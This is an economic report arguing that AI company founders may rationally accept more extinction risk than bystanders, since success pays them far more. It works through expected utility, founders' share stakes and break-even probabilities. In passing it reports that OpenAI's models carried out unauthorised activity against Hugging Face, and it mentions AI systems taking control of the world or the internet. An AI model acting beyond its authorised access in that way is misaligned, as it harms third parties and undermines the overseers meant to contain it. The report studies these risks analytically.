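# Why extinction costs an AI builder no more than anyone else while success pays far more

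## The puzzle and the argument

Some of the people who run the leading AI companies believe that the technology they are developing could kill everyone on Earth. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) bases the case for this fear on two claims. The first is that engineers will be able to build a machine, possibly within a few years, that far exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for taking control of the world. The second is that unless they find a way to give the machine goals that agree with human values, it may pursue quite different goals at human expense. Many people reject one claim or the other. The puzzle is why some people who think both have a fair chance of being true still build the technology.

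In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), lawmakers, investors and millions of others were soon asking why anyone races towards a technology that its own makers think could destroy humanity. The heads of the companies had given similar warnings for years, some of them with double-digit probabilities. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the work should go more slowly than it otherwise could. Neither proposed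 giving it up, and Altman added that "pacing" does not mean stopping, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

In this report, a *builder* is a founder or chief executive who decides whether a company develops or releases an advanced AI system. A *bystander* is someone who shares the risk of extinction but owns no part of the company and has no say in the decision.

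### The inference from shared danger

A common and reassuring answer to the puzzle is that builders must be careful because they live on the same planet as everyone else. A participant in one online forum debate illustrated this with a king who wants to vaccinate all his people by a new method and takes the same vaccine himself. If the chemistry is wrong, he dies with them, so he has every reason to get it right. A commenter replying to Samin in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a forum thread critical of Anthropic, similarly asked why people at Anthropic would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) kills them along with everybody else.

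Another forum commenter started from the same thought but reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The commenter argued that if OpenAI's leaders took the danger of extinction seriously, no financial or professional incentive could rationally outweigh it, because a few more tens of millions of dollars would be useless to anyone once humanity was extinct. Since the leaders carry on anyway, the commenter inferred that they must be lying about how seriously they take the danger, or deceiving themselves.

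Matthew Barnett put the inference in economic terms in a 2025 comment on the forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at a broad range of intellectual tasks). A factory that dumps waste into a river can leave the harm to people downstream, but Barnett pointed out that an AI company's engineers and investors would die in an extinction along with everyone else. He thought that the main benefits also spread widely, through higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, so each company's own reckoning already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". Where companies appear to be racing, he thought the reason was that their leaders disagree with the critics about how large the risks and benefits are.

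These objections are partly right, since a builder who expects to die in the catastrophe has a reason for caution that the factory owner lacks. But that reason may not be strong enough to deter the builder, who is choosing a gamble that may end in death or in enormous success. The two commenters who set money against extinction treat it as a choice between the two, in which nobody sane would choose the money. People such as roofers and deep-sea divers regularly accept mortal risks for pay, without being indifferent to their own lives or lying about the danger. Somebody made a similar reply in the debate about the king. Few people would accept a medicine that kills every patient within a week. But if it harms one patient in ten, or kills only after ten years, a ruler who stands to profit greatly from a private deal with the country that supplies it may well talk himself into accepting it.

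Häggström gives a smaller example in which the person in charge shares the danger. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. The driver proposed the jump even though the crash would kill the driver too.

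### The argument in steps

Häggström's driver gains the same five minutes as the passengers. Suppose instead that someone has promised the driver a fortune for arriving on time. The odds of a crash are what they were and so is the number of dead, but now the driver has a reason to jump that nobody in the back seat has. The argument about AI builders has this structure:

1. Extinction costs the builder one life, as it costs every bystander one life.
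2. Success pays the builder far more, in wealth and power, than it pays a bystander.
3. The builder weighs mainly personal outcomes.
4. So the builder accepts a higher probability of extinction than bystanders would.

Economists use the term *externality* for a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A householder who gives a loud party, for example, enjoys the music while the neighbours lose sleep. Extinction would be an extreme case, since a builder who caused it would lose their own life but also kill some eight billion other people.

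The builder and the bystanders would accept different levels of risk because extinction would kill them all, while success would pay the builder more. The number of deaths alone doesn't explain the difference. If success paid every person on Earth the same amount, and everyone had the same preferences about life and money, a purely selfish builder would ignore eight billion other people's gains as well as their deaths. The builder would then face the same gamble as each bystander and want to stop at the same level of risk. This is the strongest form of Barnett's point.

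The point to dispute is whether success really benefits an AI builder far more than anyone else. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone, trades faster growth against a chance of extinction. Barnett correctly observes that nothing in the model lets one party take the gains while another bears the risk. But the model has no separate parties whose interests could diverge, so we cannot use it to determine whether a founder and a bystander would make the same choice. Both may well benefit from cheaper medicine, but very few people will own the company or control what its systems do.

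The second concept is *expected utility*. To find it, take each possible outcome, multiply its value to a person by its probability, and add up the results. Someone who takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning has done a rough version of this sum, setting the small nuisance of carrying it against the misery of a soaking times the chance of rain. For a builder, write *p* for the probability of extinction if the project goes ahead. Going ahead is the better choice, in this sense, when

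*p* × (value of extinction) + (1 − *p*) × (value of success) > value of not going ahead.

A bystander can put their own values into the same inequality. If the bystander and the builder differ only in how much they value success, and the builder values it more, then the left-hand side stays above the right at higher values of *p* for the builder. This is all the numbered argument concludes. For extinction to outweigh every possible incentive, it would have to be infinitely bad, so that even the smallest *p* ruled the project out. People who cross a road to buy a newspaper don't treat death as infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of it for a small benefit. A more modest claim, that no realistic prize could justify a 10% or 20% chance of one's own death, may still be true of many people, but it needs numbers to support it.

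*Diminishing marginal utility* is the tendency of each further dollar to add less to a person's welfare than the one before. An extra thousand dollars can clear a waiter's rent arrears, while a millionaire would barely notice it. This is a problem for the argument because most builders were comfortable before they started, so a payoff a million times larger than a bystander's may be worth only a few times as much to them. But power over how the world goes, or a place in history, may not lose value as quickly as money does.

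Finally, economists define the *value of a statistical life* as the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Somebody who pays $100 for a car safety feature that lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 is acting on a value of $10 million. Almost nobody would agree to die for that amount. The figure describes choices about tiny risks, so we can't simply multiply it up for a builder who faces a much larger risk of several per cent.

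### Katja Grace's version

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), published by the AI research group AI Impacts, primary author Katja Grace disputes the idea that almost nobody will want to use an AI system once people know it has dangerous goals. She replies that what a person stands to lose by running such a risk can be small compared with what they stand to gain, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future. (Her other reply, about rival builders, is that a person loses little by going ahead if others would do so anyway.) Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

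She gives three fairly ordinary conditions for this to happen. The action must bring only a chance of extinction, or a distant extinction, so that the person can still expect to enjoy the benefits. It must benefit the person materially. And the person must not value humanity's survival far more than everything else. In one of her examples, a client can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that resources are flowing to AI systems and that humanity is slowly losing power as a result, and regrets this, but hiring the AI lawyer adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

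Her other example is closer to the builder's position. A developer must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to call the project off. They believe that models will threaten humanity's existence at some unknown scale, and they see a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value the future of humanity a lot, "but not ten times ...". Calling off the project would be a huge blow to that career and would save, in expectation, only 1% of humanity's future.

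Suppose the whole career is worth 1 and humanity's future is worth 10, a little more than Grace's developer would allow. Deploying the model then carries an expected loss of 1% of 10, or 0.1. If calling off the project would wreck half the career, stopping means a loss of 0.5, five times as much. The developer would have to value humanity's future at fifty careers for the two losses to be equal. Plenty of people would say they value it that highly, or far more highly. Grace replies that people seldom behave as if they did, since they rarely send large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

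A 1% risk may also recur. Häggström warns that a risk that seems tolerable for one release will presumably seem tolerable for the next, and for every competitor's releases. If each release carries an independent 1% risk, the chance that humanity has survived falls below one half after 69 releases.

Grace's developer weighs a career against the future of humanity but, unlike the builder in the numbered argument, does not count their own death. Grace could reasonably leave it out because she thought that in many scenarios the harm would take decades to arrive. That assumption fits badly with the warnings of 2026. A builder who agrees with Hubinger about the coming decade, or with Amodei, who said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, cannot expect to spend a long life enjoying the proceeds first. For such a person, the 1% is also the chance of dying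 soon, so they have more to lose by going ahead than Grace's developer does. Going ahead may still be worth the risk to someone who values success enough.

### Whether it is rational and whether it is the reason

The claim that going ahead can be rational for a builder, given what the builder wants and believes, is different from the claim that this is why actual builders go ahead. People who discuss the puzzle often confuse the two. The commenter who concluded that OpenAI's leaders must be lying or deceiving themselves saw no third possibility. There is one if the gamble can be rational for someone who believes in the danger. A leader's decision to continue is then poor evidence of insincerity, and no better evidence that the leader has worked out the odds and liked them.

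*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a cynical version of the incentive answer. In this version, builders assume that somebody will build the AI regardless, so they may as well get rich first, and perhaps end up ruling the Earth if it doesn't kill them. The supplement says this has some truth but is overstated. It gives more weight to a professional culture used to extreme risk, the ordinary optimism of people who found companies, and the gap between saying that everyone may die and really expecting it. For comparison, it cites bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

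They also point to inventors who were killed by their own inventions, even though the risk to themselves gave them a reason to be careful. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, had built a working rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929. The next year one of his experimental engines exploded and killed him. Such stories show that the king in the vaccine story might poison himself without any secret deal, by being too sure of his chemistry. They cannot show how often inventors take proper care of themselves, because there are only a handful of them and they were chosen because they ended badly.

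Häggström, who admits that speculating about other people's psychology is fraught, rules out ignorance of the danger, because the company heads have talked about it so often. He thinks four explanations all contribute: the thought that someone else would do it anyway, the belief that humanity will be better off if one's own company gets there first, a macho confidence in solving the safety problem in time, and short-term company and market incentives. Only the last resembles the numbered argument, and even it concerns next year's competition more than a founder's eventual reward.

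The argument is one of many possible explanations of builders' motives, and their private reasons are hard to observe. The claim about rationality is easier to examine, because it depends on how bad extinction is for a builder, how good success is, and how much the builder cares about anyone else. That claim matters even if no builder has ever reasoned this way. If overconfidence were the only problem, better evidence of the danger would make builders as cautious as bystanders want them to be. But a builder who stands to gain much more than bystanders do could accept all of that evidence and still want to go ahead at a level of risk where they would stop.

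## What extinction takes from a builder and what success gives

The argument about AI builders starts from the claim that a builder would lose one life in an extinction, the same as everyone else. This is true if we only count lives. But people also measure a death by the years of life lost, or by how much money the victim would have paid to avoid it, and by those measures a builder and a bystander can lose different amounts.

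### A builder's death in years and in money

In years, the loss depends on age. Four of Anthropic's seven founders were between 34 and 42 when the company filed its prospectus, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) gives the chief executive's year of birth as 1983. An American of about that age can expect to live for roughly another forty years. A child starting school would lose nearly twice as many, and a retired teacher of eighty perhaps nine or ten. The founders would therefore lose about as much as a typical adult. Elon Musk, who is in his mid-fifties and controls xAI, the company behind the Grok models, would lose rather less. (If AI made lives much longer, everyone would have more years at stake.)

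Measured in money, extinction costs a builder more than most people, because the value of a statistical life rises with income. A surgeon will usually pay more than a cleaner for the same improvement in a car's brakes. Economists measure this with an *income elasticity*, the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs to estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries.

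US government agencies value an average American's life at $10 million or more, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). For somebody with a thousand times the average income, the $10 million would become about $320 million if the value of life has an income elasticity of 0.5, and $10 billion if the elasticity is 1. The true figure could lie outside that range, because the wages of miners and lorry drivers are very weak evidence of what a billionaire would pay to reduce a risk of death.

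This doesn't refute the first premise. A founder may put a price of $10 billion on their own life, a thousand times what the rest of us would put on ours, but that is largely because of diminishing marginal utility: a billionaire would hardly miss the money. It doesn't follow that death is a thousand times worse for the founder than for the cleaner, or that the founder has a thousand times more reason to be careful. And if we measure the founder's loss in dollars that the founder hardly values, we must measure the gains in the same dollars.

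Wealth does weaken the case for gambling in another way, because people who are already rich have a very comfortable life to lose. A founder with $20 billion in the bank has less reason to risk everything than the same founder had at thirty, with a salary and a business plan.

### Why the private loss stops at one life

In most industries, the more people a company harms, the more it has to pay. If a drug kills a hundred patients, their families can sue the manufacturer. Prosecutors may charge the executives, customers will leave, and the founder may be disgraced. At $10 million per death, the damages alone would come to $1 billion, and two hundred deaths would double that. These consequences give even a callous manager a reason to avoid harming patients.

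AI companies face the same pressure when something goes wrong and everyone survives. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident that July, when the company's models carried out unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, the suit alleges that OpenAI did not adequately contain its experimental systems, and OpenAI disputes this. The company had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

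At the American rate of $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would come to $80 quadrillion, but after an extinction there would be no attorney general or court to make the builder pay. The builder would lose their own life and owe nothing for the others. A purely selfish builder therefore has no more to fear from an AI that kills everyone on Earth than from one that kills only the builder.

Extinction would remove blame as well, since no one would be left to think badly of the builder. A careless pilot who dies in a crash, by contrast, may leave a widow, a ruined reputation and an airline that has to pay the passengers' families. Some pilots presumably fly more carefully because they care about those things, even though they wouldn't be there to see them. Extinction would also destroy anything the builder had hoped to leave behind, such as children, a company or a place in the history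 books. "One life" may therefore mean more to a person than their own remaining years, but bystanders would lose their children too.

Governments can still act in advance. They could fine a company for taking the risk, require a licence, or close a laboratory. Such measures would deter a selfish builder because they would apply while the builder was alive. The threat of a lawsuit after extinction can't deter that builder, however large the damages.

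### What selfish people would pay to stay alive

One life is still a great deal to lose, so a builder who cared about nobody else might be very careful. Jones's paper helps to show how careful, because its main calculation places no value on future generations and assumes that people care only about their own lives and consumption. Jones asks how much of their income these people would give up to make AI less likely to kill them.

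He calculates that someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but the payment protects all the person's remaining years. If the danger falls within the next ten to twenty years, spreading the payment over that time would take 5% to 10% of income each year.

Jones then compares AI with Covid-19. The virus had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back economic activity enough to lower gross domestic product (GDP) by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worth making. He admits that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. In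 earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had estimated that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

A more important limit of the comparison, for builders and bystanders, is that people who stayed at home in 2020 made themselves safer straight away, but a bystander can't avoid an AI catastrophe that way. A single household that spent $100,000 on AI safety would hardly change the risk, though a builder who spent money on it might change the risk quite a lot.

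Jones's full model has one typical person who stands in for the whole population and divides income between consumption and safety. Extinction can happen once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person keeps buying safety until another dollar of it would be worth no more than the consumption that the dollar could have bought instead. This gives a formula:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

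Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on safety. Value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption, or about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000. Jones first uses deliberately low figures for all three terms: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180. Their product is 1.8%, which already implies spending nearly 2% of GDP on safety.

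Solving the model properly gives a much larger number. The main case assumes that the risk begins at 1%, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. On these assumptions, selfish people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the risk begins at 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%.

Since nobody knows the right figures, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones, drawing the initial risk from between zero and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The result therefore depends heavily on whether safety research works. Even so, Jones said in slides from August 2025 that spending a third of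 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify.

Selfishness alone can therefore give a builder a strong reason to pay for safety, but a builder who pays for it may still have no intention of giving up building AI. Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on safety. Like the model of his that Barnett used, this one has no separate founder who gets a larger share of the benefits.

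Suppose a founder values their own life at $10 billion, the higher of the two figures for a person with a thousand times the average income. To avoid a 1% risk of death, they would pay $100 million, or 0.5% of a $20 billion fortune. So even if they place a very high value on their life, the fortune far outweighs a 1% risk. This method doesn't extend to a risk of 10% or 20%.

Jones sees that the AI companies' interests differ from everyone else's. He says their actions clearly carry huge externalities, and he raises the idea of taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research.

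### What the founders own

The best figures for a builder's payoff come from Anthropic, which had to publish who owned its shares when it first sold them to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), in November 2026. Each of its seven founders has roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), raising the value of his stake to $23.1 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) estimates that the founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, although the share counts in the prospectus put the value closer to $140 billion.

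Only a little of this is cash. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering at $83, for roughly $280 million before tax and fees. The value of the other 98.6% of the holding rises and falls with the market. The shares had opened that morning at $111.50, and Amodei's stake lost $3.4 billion by the close. The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

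Sam Altman runs OpenAI but has no direct stake in it. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he turned down equity in the company's early days, earns a salary of around $76,000, and now thinks he should have listened to his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had urged him to take equity. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion on paper earlier in 2026. Altman's fortune comes largely from investments in other companies, including Reddit and Stripe, and Forbes put it at $3.1 billion on 7 November, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026).

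OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so any valuation of Brockman's stake depends on the price private investors last agreed to pay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the company first hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It was valued at $852 billion in March. A founder who sold a $30 billion stake in a hurry would probably get less than that.

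Musk's stake in xAI is harder to separate from his other wealth, because his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Before the listing, The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reported a target value of $1.75 trillion, which would put Musk on course to become the first trillionaire. Much of that value comes from rockets and satellites. The AI division lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

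Musk's pay is an unusually clear example of a reward that depends on success. One award of 302.1 million shares, which replaced an earlier award from xAI, pays out if SpaceX completes data centres beyond the Earth and its market value passes a series of goals, the highest being $6.6 trillion. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing* adds that Musk agreed not to sell his shares for 366 days after trading began.

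Paper wealth may strengthen the second premise, even though a founder can't spend it. A founder who called off the project would not keep the $20 billion, because the share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn from future systems, and many of them would sell if it stopped building any. So the founder has to choose between a risky fortune and a much smaller safe one. The size of the safe one depends on the kind of halt. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 from models that already existed, and it could keep selling them. If every company stopped at the same time, those models might lose little of their value.

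### What everyone else receives

The gap between builders and bystanders depends on what bystanders get as well as on the founder's fortune, and bystanders may get a lot. When a company invents something useful, most of the benefit usually goes to its customers, as lower prices or better products. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates how much innovators keep as Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits a firm makes by capturing the returns from its own innovation. In American business since the Second World War, they kept about 2.2% of the total benefit by this estimate, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They captured about 7% at first, but that share shrank over time.

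Innovators keep little of the value they create, mostly because of competition. If an alchemist learned to turn lead into gold, they would be rich until other people learned how, and then gold would cost little more than lead. Barnett's claim that the benefits of AI will spread widely fits the history of innovation well. If AI companies are ordinary innovators, roughly 98% of the value they create will go to other people.

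But everyone else's share is divided among billions of people. Suppose Anthropic's value at the offer price, around $1.5 trillion, is the 2.2% of the total benefit that innovators keep. The total would then be about $68 trillion, and roughly $67 trillion would go to everyone else, or about $8,300 each if shared equally among eight billion people. A founder with $20 billion would have 2.4 million times as much. This estimate is crude, because a share price is only a forecast and includes ordinary returns on investors' money. But even if the ratio is ten times too high, the founder would still gain hundreds of thousands of times as much as the average person.

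Some bystanders will also fare much better or worse than the average. A patient whose cancer an AI system helps to cure gains far more than $8,300, while a translator who loses her job may be worse off even if the technology succeeds. Some people who share the risk will also be very small investors, because they own a few Anthropic shares through a pension fund.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over decades of ordinary competition, and it might not apply to a company far ahead of its rivals. If nobody could copy its system, the company could charge each customer almost as much as the system was worth to them. It might also stop renting the system out and use it to run its own laboratories, factories and investment funds. If the AI were good at AI research, it could extend the company's lead further. Suppose the company kept 90% of the same $68 trillion. A founder with the same fraction of the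 company would then gain about $820 billion, nearly a billion times the average of around $850 for everyone else.

Investors have overestimated innovators' profits before. In an example based on the technology boom of the late 1990s, Nordhaus calculated that if productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year and companies had kept 90% of the benefit, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion. This was close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. But innovators had historically kept only about 2.2% of the benefit, and many of those shares soon collapsed. AI valuations may rest on similarly optimistic assumptions.

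So far the AI companies also seem to be sharing the proceeds with customers and suppliers. WGCU describes OpenAI and Anthropic as closely matched, so a customer who dislikes one company's prices can go to the other. Suppliers take a large part of the money. Anthropic has committed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times, and Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for some of it. Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

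Something like Nordhaus's figure is reasonable, then, for today's chatbots and coding tools, but it is less reliable for the systems the argument is about. An AI able to take control of the world from humanity would have to be far more capable than anything people could use to resist it, and the first company to build one might well have a long lead over its competitors. If so, bystanders could get the smallest share of the profits from the AI that endangers them most.

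### Power as a separate gain

Altman is a difficult case for the argument if it counts only money. He runs OpenAI and would die in an extinction, but he has no direct stake that would make him rich if the company succeeds. He does decide a good deal about how the technology develops, and someone might value that for its own sake. Altman seems to recognise temptations other than wealth. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies cannot let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way of safety.

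The simplest kind of power is control of the company. Musk keeps 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, so he can outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic's founders have less individual control. They share a single special stock certificate that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to a companion article by Financial Express. Dario Amodei would therefore need the support of at least three other founders to win such a vote. A separate trust can also appoint and remove most of the board, and could do so if it disagreed with the company's direction.

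Controlling an AI company could bring far more power if the company had the best AI in the world. Its leaders could decide who could use the system and what it would refuse to do. They might have millions of AI workers that never went on strike or spoke to a journalist. A government that wanted the system for its army or tax office would have to bargain with them, and they might know more about the government's affairs than its own ministers did. In the extreme case, they could command a machine that nobody else could resist. Altman has treated this kind of concentration as a danger. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that he argued, in a post published alongside OpenAI's first steps towards a share sale in June 2026, that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI.

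A builder can't count on keeping this power. A government might seize the system, employees might refuse to cooperate, or the board might dismiss the chief executive. The power also depends on the AI doing what the builder wants, and people who fear extinction doubt that it will. Power should therefore account for only part of the value of success, and it is hard to say how much.

Even so, power may keep its value after money loses it, because someone who wants to change the world may never run out of uses for power. If Musk hopes to move a million people to Mars, a condition of another of his share awards, the second half-million settlers may matter as much to him as the first. To a philanthropist who wants to cure diseases, the thousandth cure may matter as much as the first. For people like these, a thousand times more resources might be worth close to a thousand times as much.

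The last gain in power can even be worth more than the earlier ones. A shareholder who goes from 10% to 20% of the votes may gain very little, because others can still outvote them, but going from 49.9% to 50.1% gives them control. The same is roughly true of countries and armies when a small advantage decides who wins. A builder close to a decisive lead might then accept more danger for the last step than for all the earlier ones.

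Not everyone feels this way about power. Many people would find it exhausting to run a large company, let alone a world, and the Mars enthusiast might be satisfied with a modest colony. No study has measured how the value of control over advanced AI changes as a person gets more of it. The claim that this value needn't level off is therefore only about what a builder could want, and it would be a mistake to assume that every founder wants unlimited power.

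A company can grow rich by making its customers richer too, but when a builder gains the final power to decide what an AI system does, someone else loses that power. A bystander could end up with cheaper medicine, a larger income and much less influence over their government. Some people would happily accept that. Others would consider a world under one company's control only slightly better than the present, or worse, and would not risk even a small chance of extinction for it.

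## The break-even probability of catastrophe

Builders and bystanders who agree about the odds of extinction may still want to stop at different levels of risk. Each person's limit is their *break-even probability*, the probability of extinction at which they are indifferent between going ahead and stopping. They want the project to continue if the actual risk is lower and to stop if it is higher.

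### How to calculate it

U(success) is the value of a person's life if the project succeeds, and U(no AI) is its value if nobody builds the system. The zero point is arbitrary, so we set it at death. Every other value then measures how much better a life is than death.

Extinction then adds nothing to expected utility, so going ahead is worth (1 − *p*) × U(success). The person is indifferent when this equals U(no AI). Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

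*p\** = 1 − U(no AI) ÷ U(success).

Suppose a nurse would value her life at 100 without AI and at 125 with it. Her break-even probability is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. To accept a 50% risk, she would have to expect AI to make her life twice as good. If she expects AI to change nothing for her, she should accept no risk.

The hard part is saying how much better success would make a life. Measuring the improvement in money gives absurd results. If utility rose in proportion to spending, a thousandfold gain would justify a risk of 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9%. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would accept a 99.9% chance of dying for a 0.1% chance of spending $40 million a year. Even a tenfold gain would justify a 90% risk. Roofers accept some danger for their pay, but nobody would accept risks this high.

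Proportional utility also conflicts with what people pay for safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the source of the model that Barnett relied on, begins with the usual American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who has 40 years left. That comes to about $250,000 for each year. Jones puts average consumption, the amount a person spends on goods and services, at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If utility were proportional to spending, it would be worth only one. (The journal version of the paper is Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024).)

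### Two ways to value a fortune

We therefore need a utility function with diminishing marginal utility. Economists describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls with a number called the *risk aversion coefficient*, written γ (gamma). Jones uses a standard family of functions:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1.

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of the American average, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *ū* sets how much better than death an ordinary life is. Jones chooses it so that a year of life at average consumption is worth six years of that consumption, which gives:

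- for γ = 1, *u* = 6 + ln *c*;
- for γ = 2, *u* = 7 − 1/*c*.

Both functions give an average person a utility of 6 and barely differ for small gains, but they differ greatly for large ones. With γ = 1, every tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3 to utility, whether it takes a person from $40,000 to $400,000 or from $40 million to $400 million, and utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, a tenfold increase takes an average person from 6 to 6.9, a second takes them only to 6.99, and their utility never reaches 7 however much they consume.

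The figures in the table below are original calculations from these two functions and do not appear in Jones's paper. They are static, so consumption either jumps once, immediately and for the rest of the person's life, or stays the same. Each person counts only their own life and spending.

| Person | Consumption without AI (US average = 1) | Consumption if AI succeeds | Break-even probability, γ = 1 | Break-even probability, γ = 2 |
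|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | 10 | 28% | 13% |
| Builder who starts at the average | 1 | 10,000 | 61% | 14.3% |
| Builder who is already rich | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 35% | about 1 in 7,000 |

For the bystander with γ = 1, for example, U(no AI) is 6 and U(success) is 6 + ln 10, or 8.3, so the break-even probability is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%.

With γ = 1, the numbered argument works as its supporters expect. A builder who starts with an ordinary income accepts any risk of catastrophe up to 61%, while a bystander accepts only up to 28%. At any risk in between, such as 40%, the builder goes ahead and the bystander would refuse. For a builder who is already rich, the gap is only seven percentage points.

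With γ = 2, the gap nearly closes. The builder who starts at the average multiplies their income by a thousand times as much as the bystander does, but their break-even probability is only 1.3 percentage points higher. This is because the bystander's tenfold gain already provides nine tenths of the most utility that extra income can add. Even infinite wealth would raise the builder's break-even probability to only 14.3%.

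The already rich builder with γ = 2 has almost nothing to gain, because another thousandfold increase in wealth raises their utility only from 6.999 to 6.999999. That gain justifies a risk of about 1 in 7,000. At a risk of 1%, bystanders would want the project to go ahead and the builder would want it stopped. This reverses the numbered argument, since the person with the most to gain in dollars should be the most worried about catastrophe.

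Anthropic's founders are already partly in this position. A founder who has roughly $280 million from the share sale and spends 4% of it a year can live on about $11 million a year, or 280 times the average, even if the rest of the stake becomes worthless. With γ = 2, no further gain, however large, would justify a risk above about 1 in 2,000, while with γ = 1, another thousandfold gain would justify a risk of up to 37%.

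### How much the bystander gets

A tenfold rise in everyone's consumption is a generous assumption. If AI only doubled the bystander's consumption, the bystander's break-even probability would fall to 10% with γ = 1 and to 8% with γ = 2. The builder who starts at the average would still accept a 61% chance of catastrophe with γ = 1 and 14.3% with γ = 2, so the gap would widen in both cases.

The gap could be far wider. The earlier estimate from Anthropic's valuation gave each other person on Earth only about $8,300. Spread over 20 years, that would raise an average American's consumption by about 1%. The bystander's break-even probability would then be about 1 in 600, whether γ is 1 or 2, because the two utility functions hardly differ for such a small gain. Other companies' technology would add to the benefit, and the same dollars would matter much more to a poor person. Still, the asymmetry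 doesn't depend entirely on γ = 1. With γ = 2, a builder who starts at the average gains little from a billion dollars instead of ten million, but a bystander who gets almost nothing still has good reason to refuse a gamble that the builder would accept.

### The one-in-three gamble

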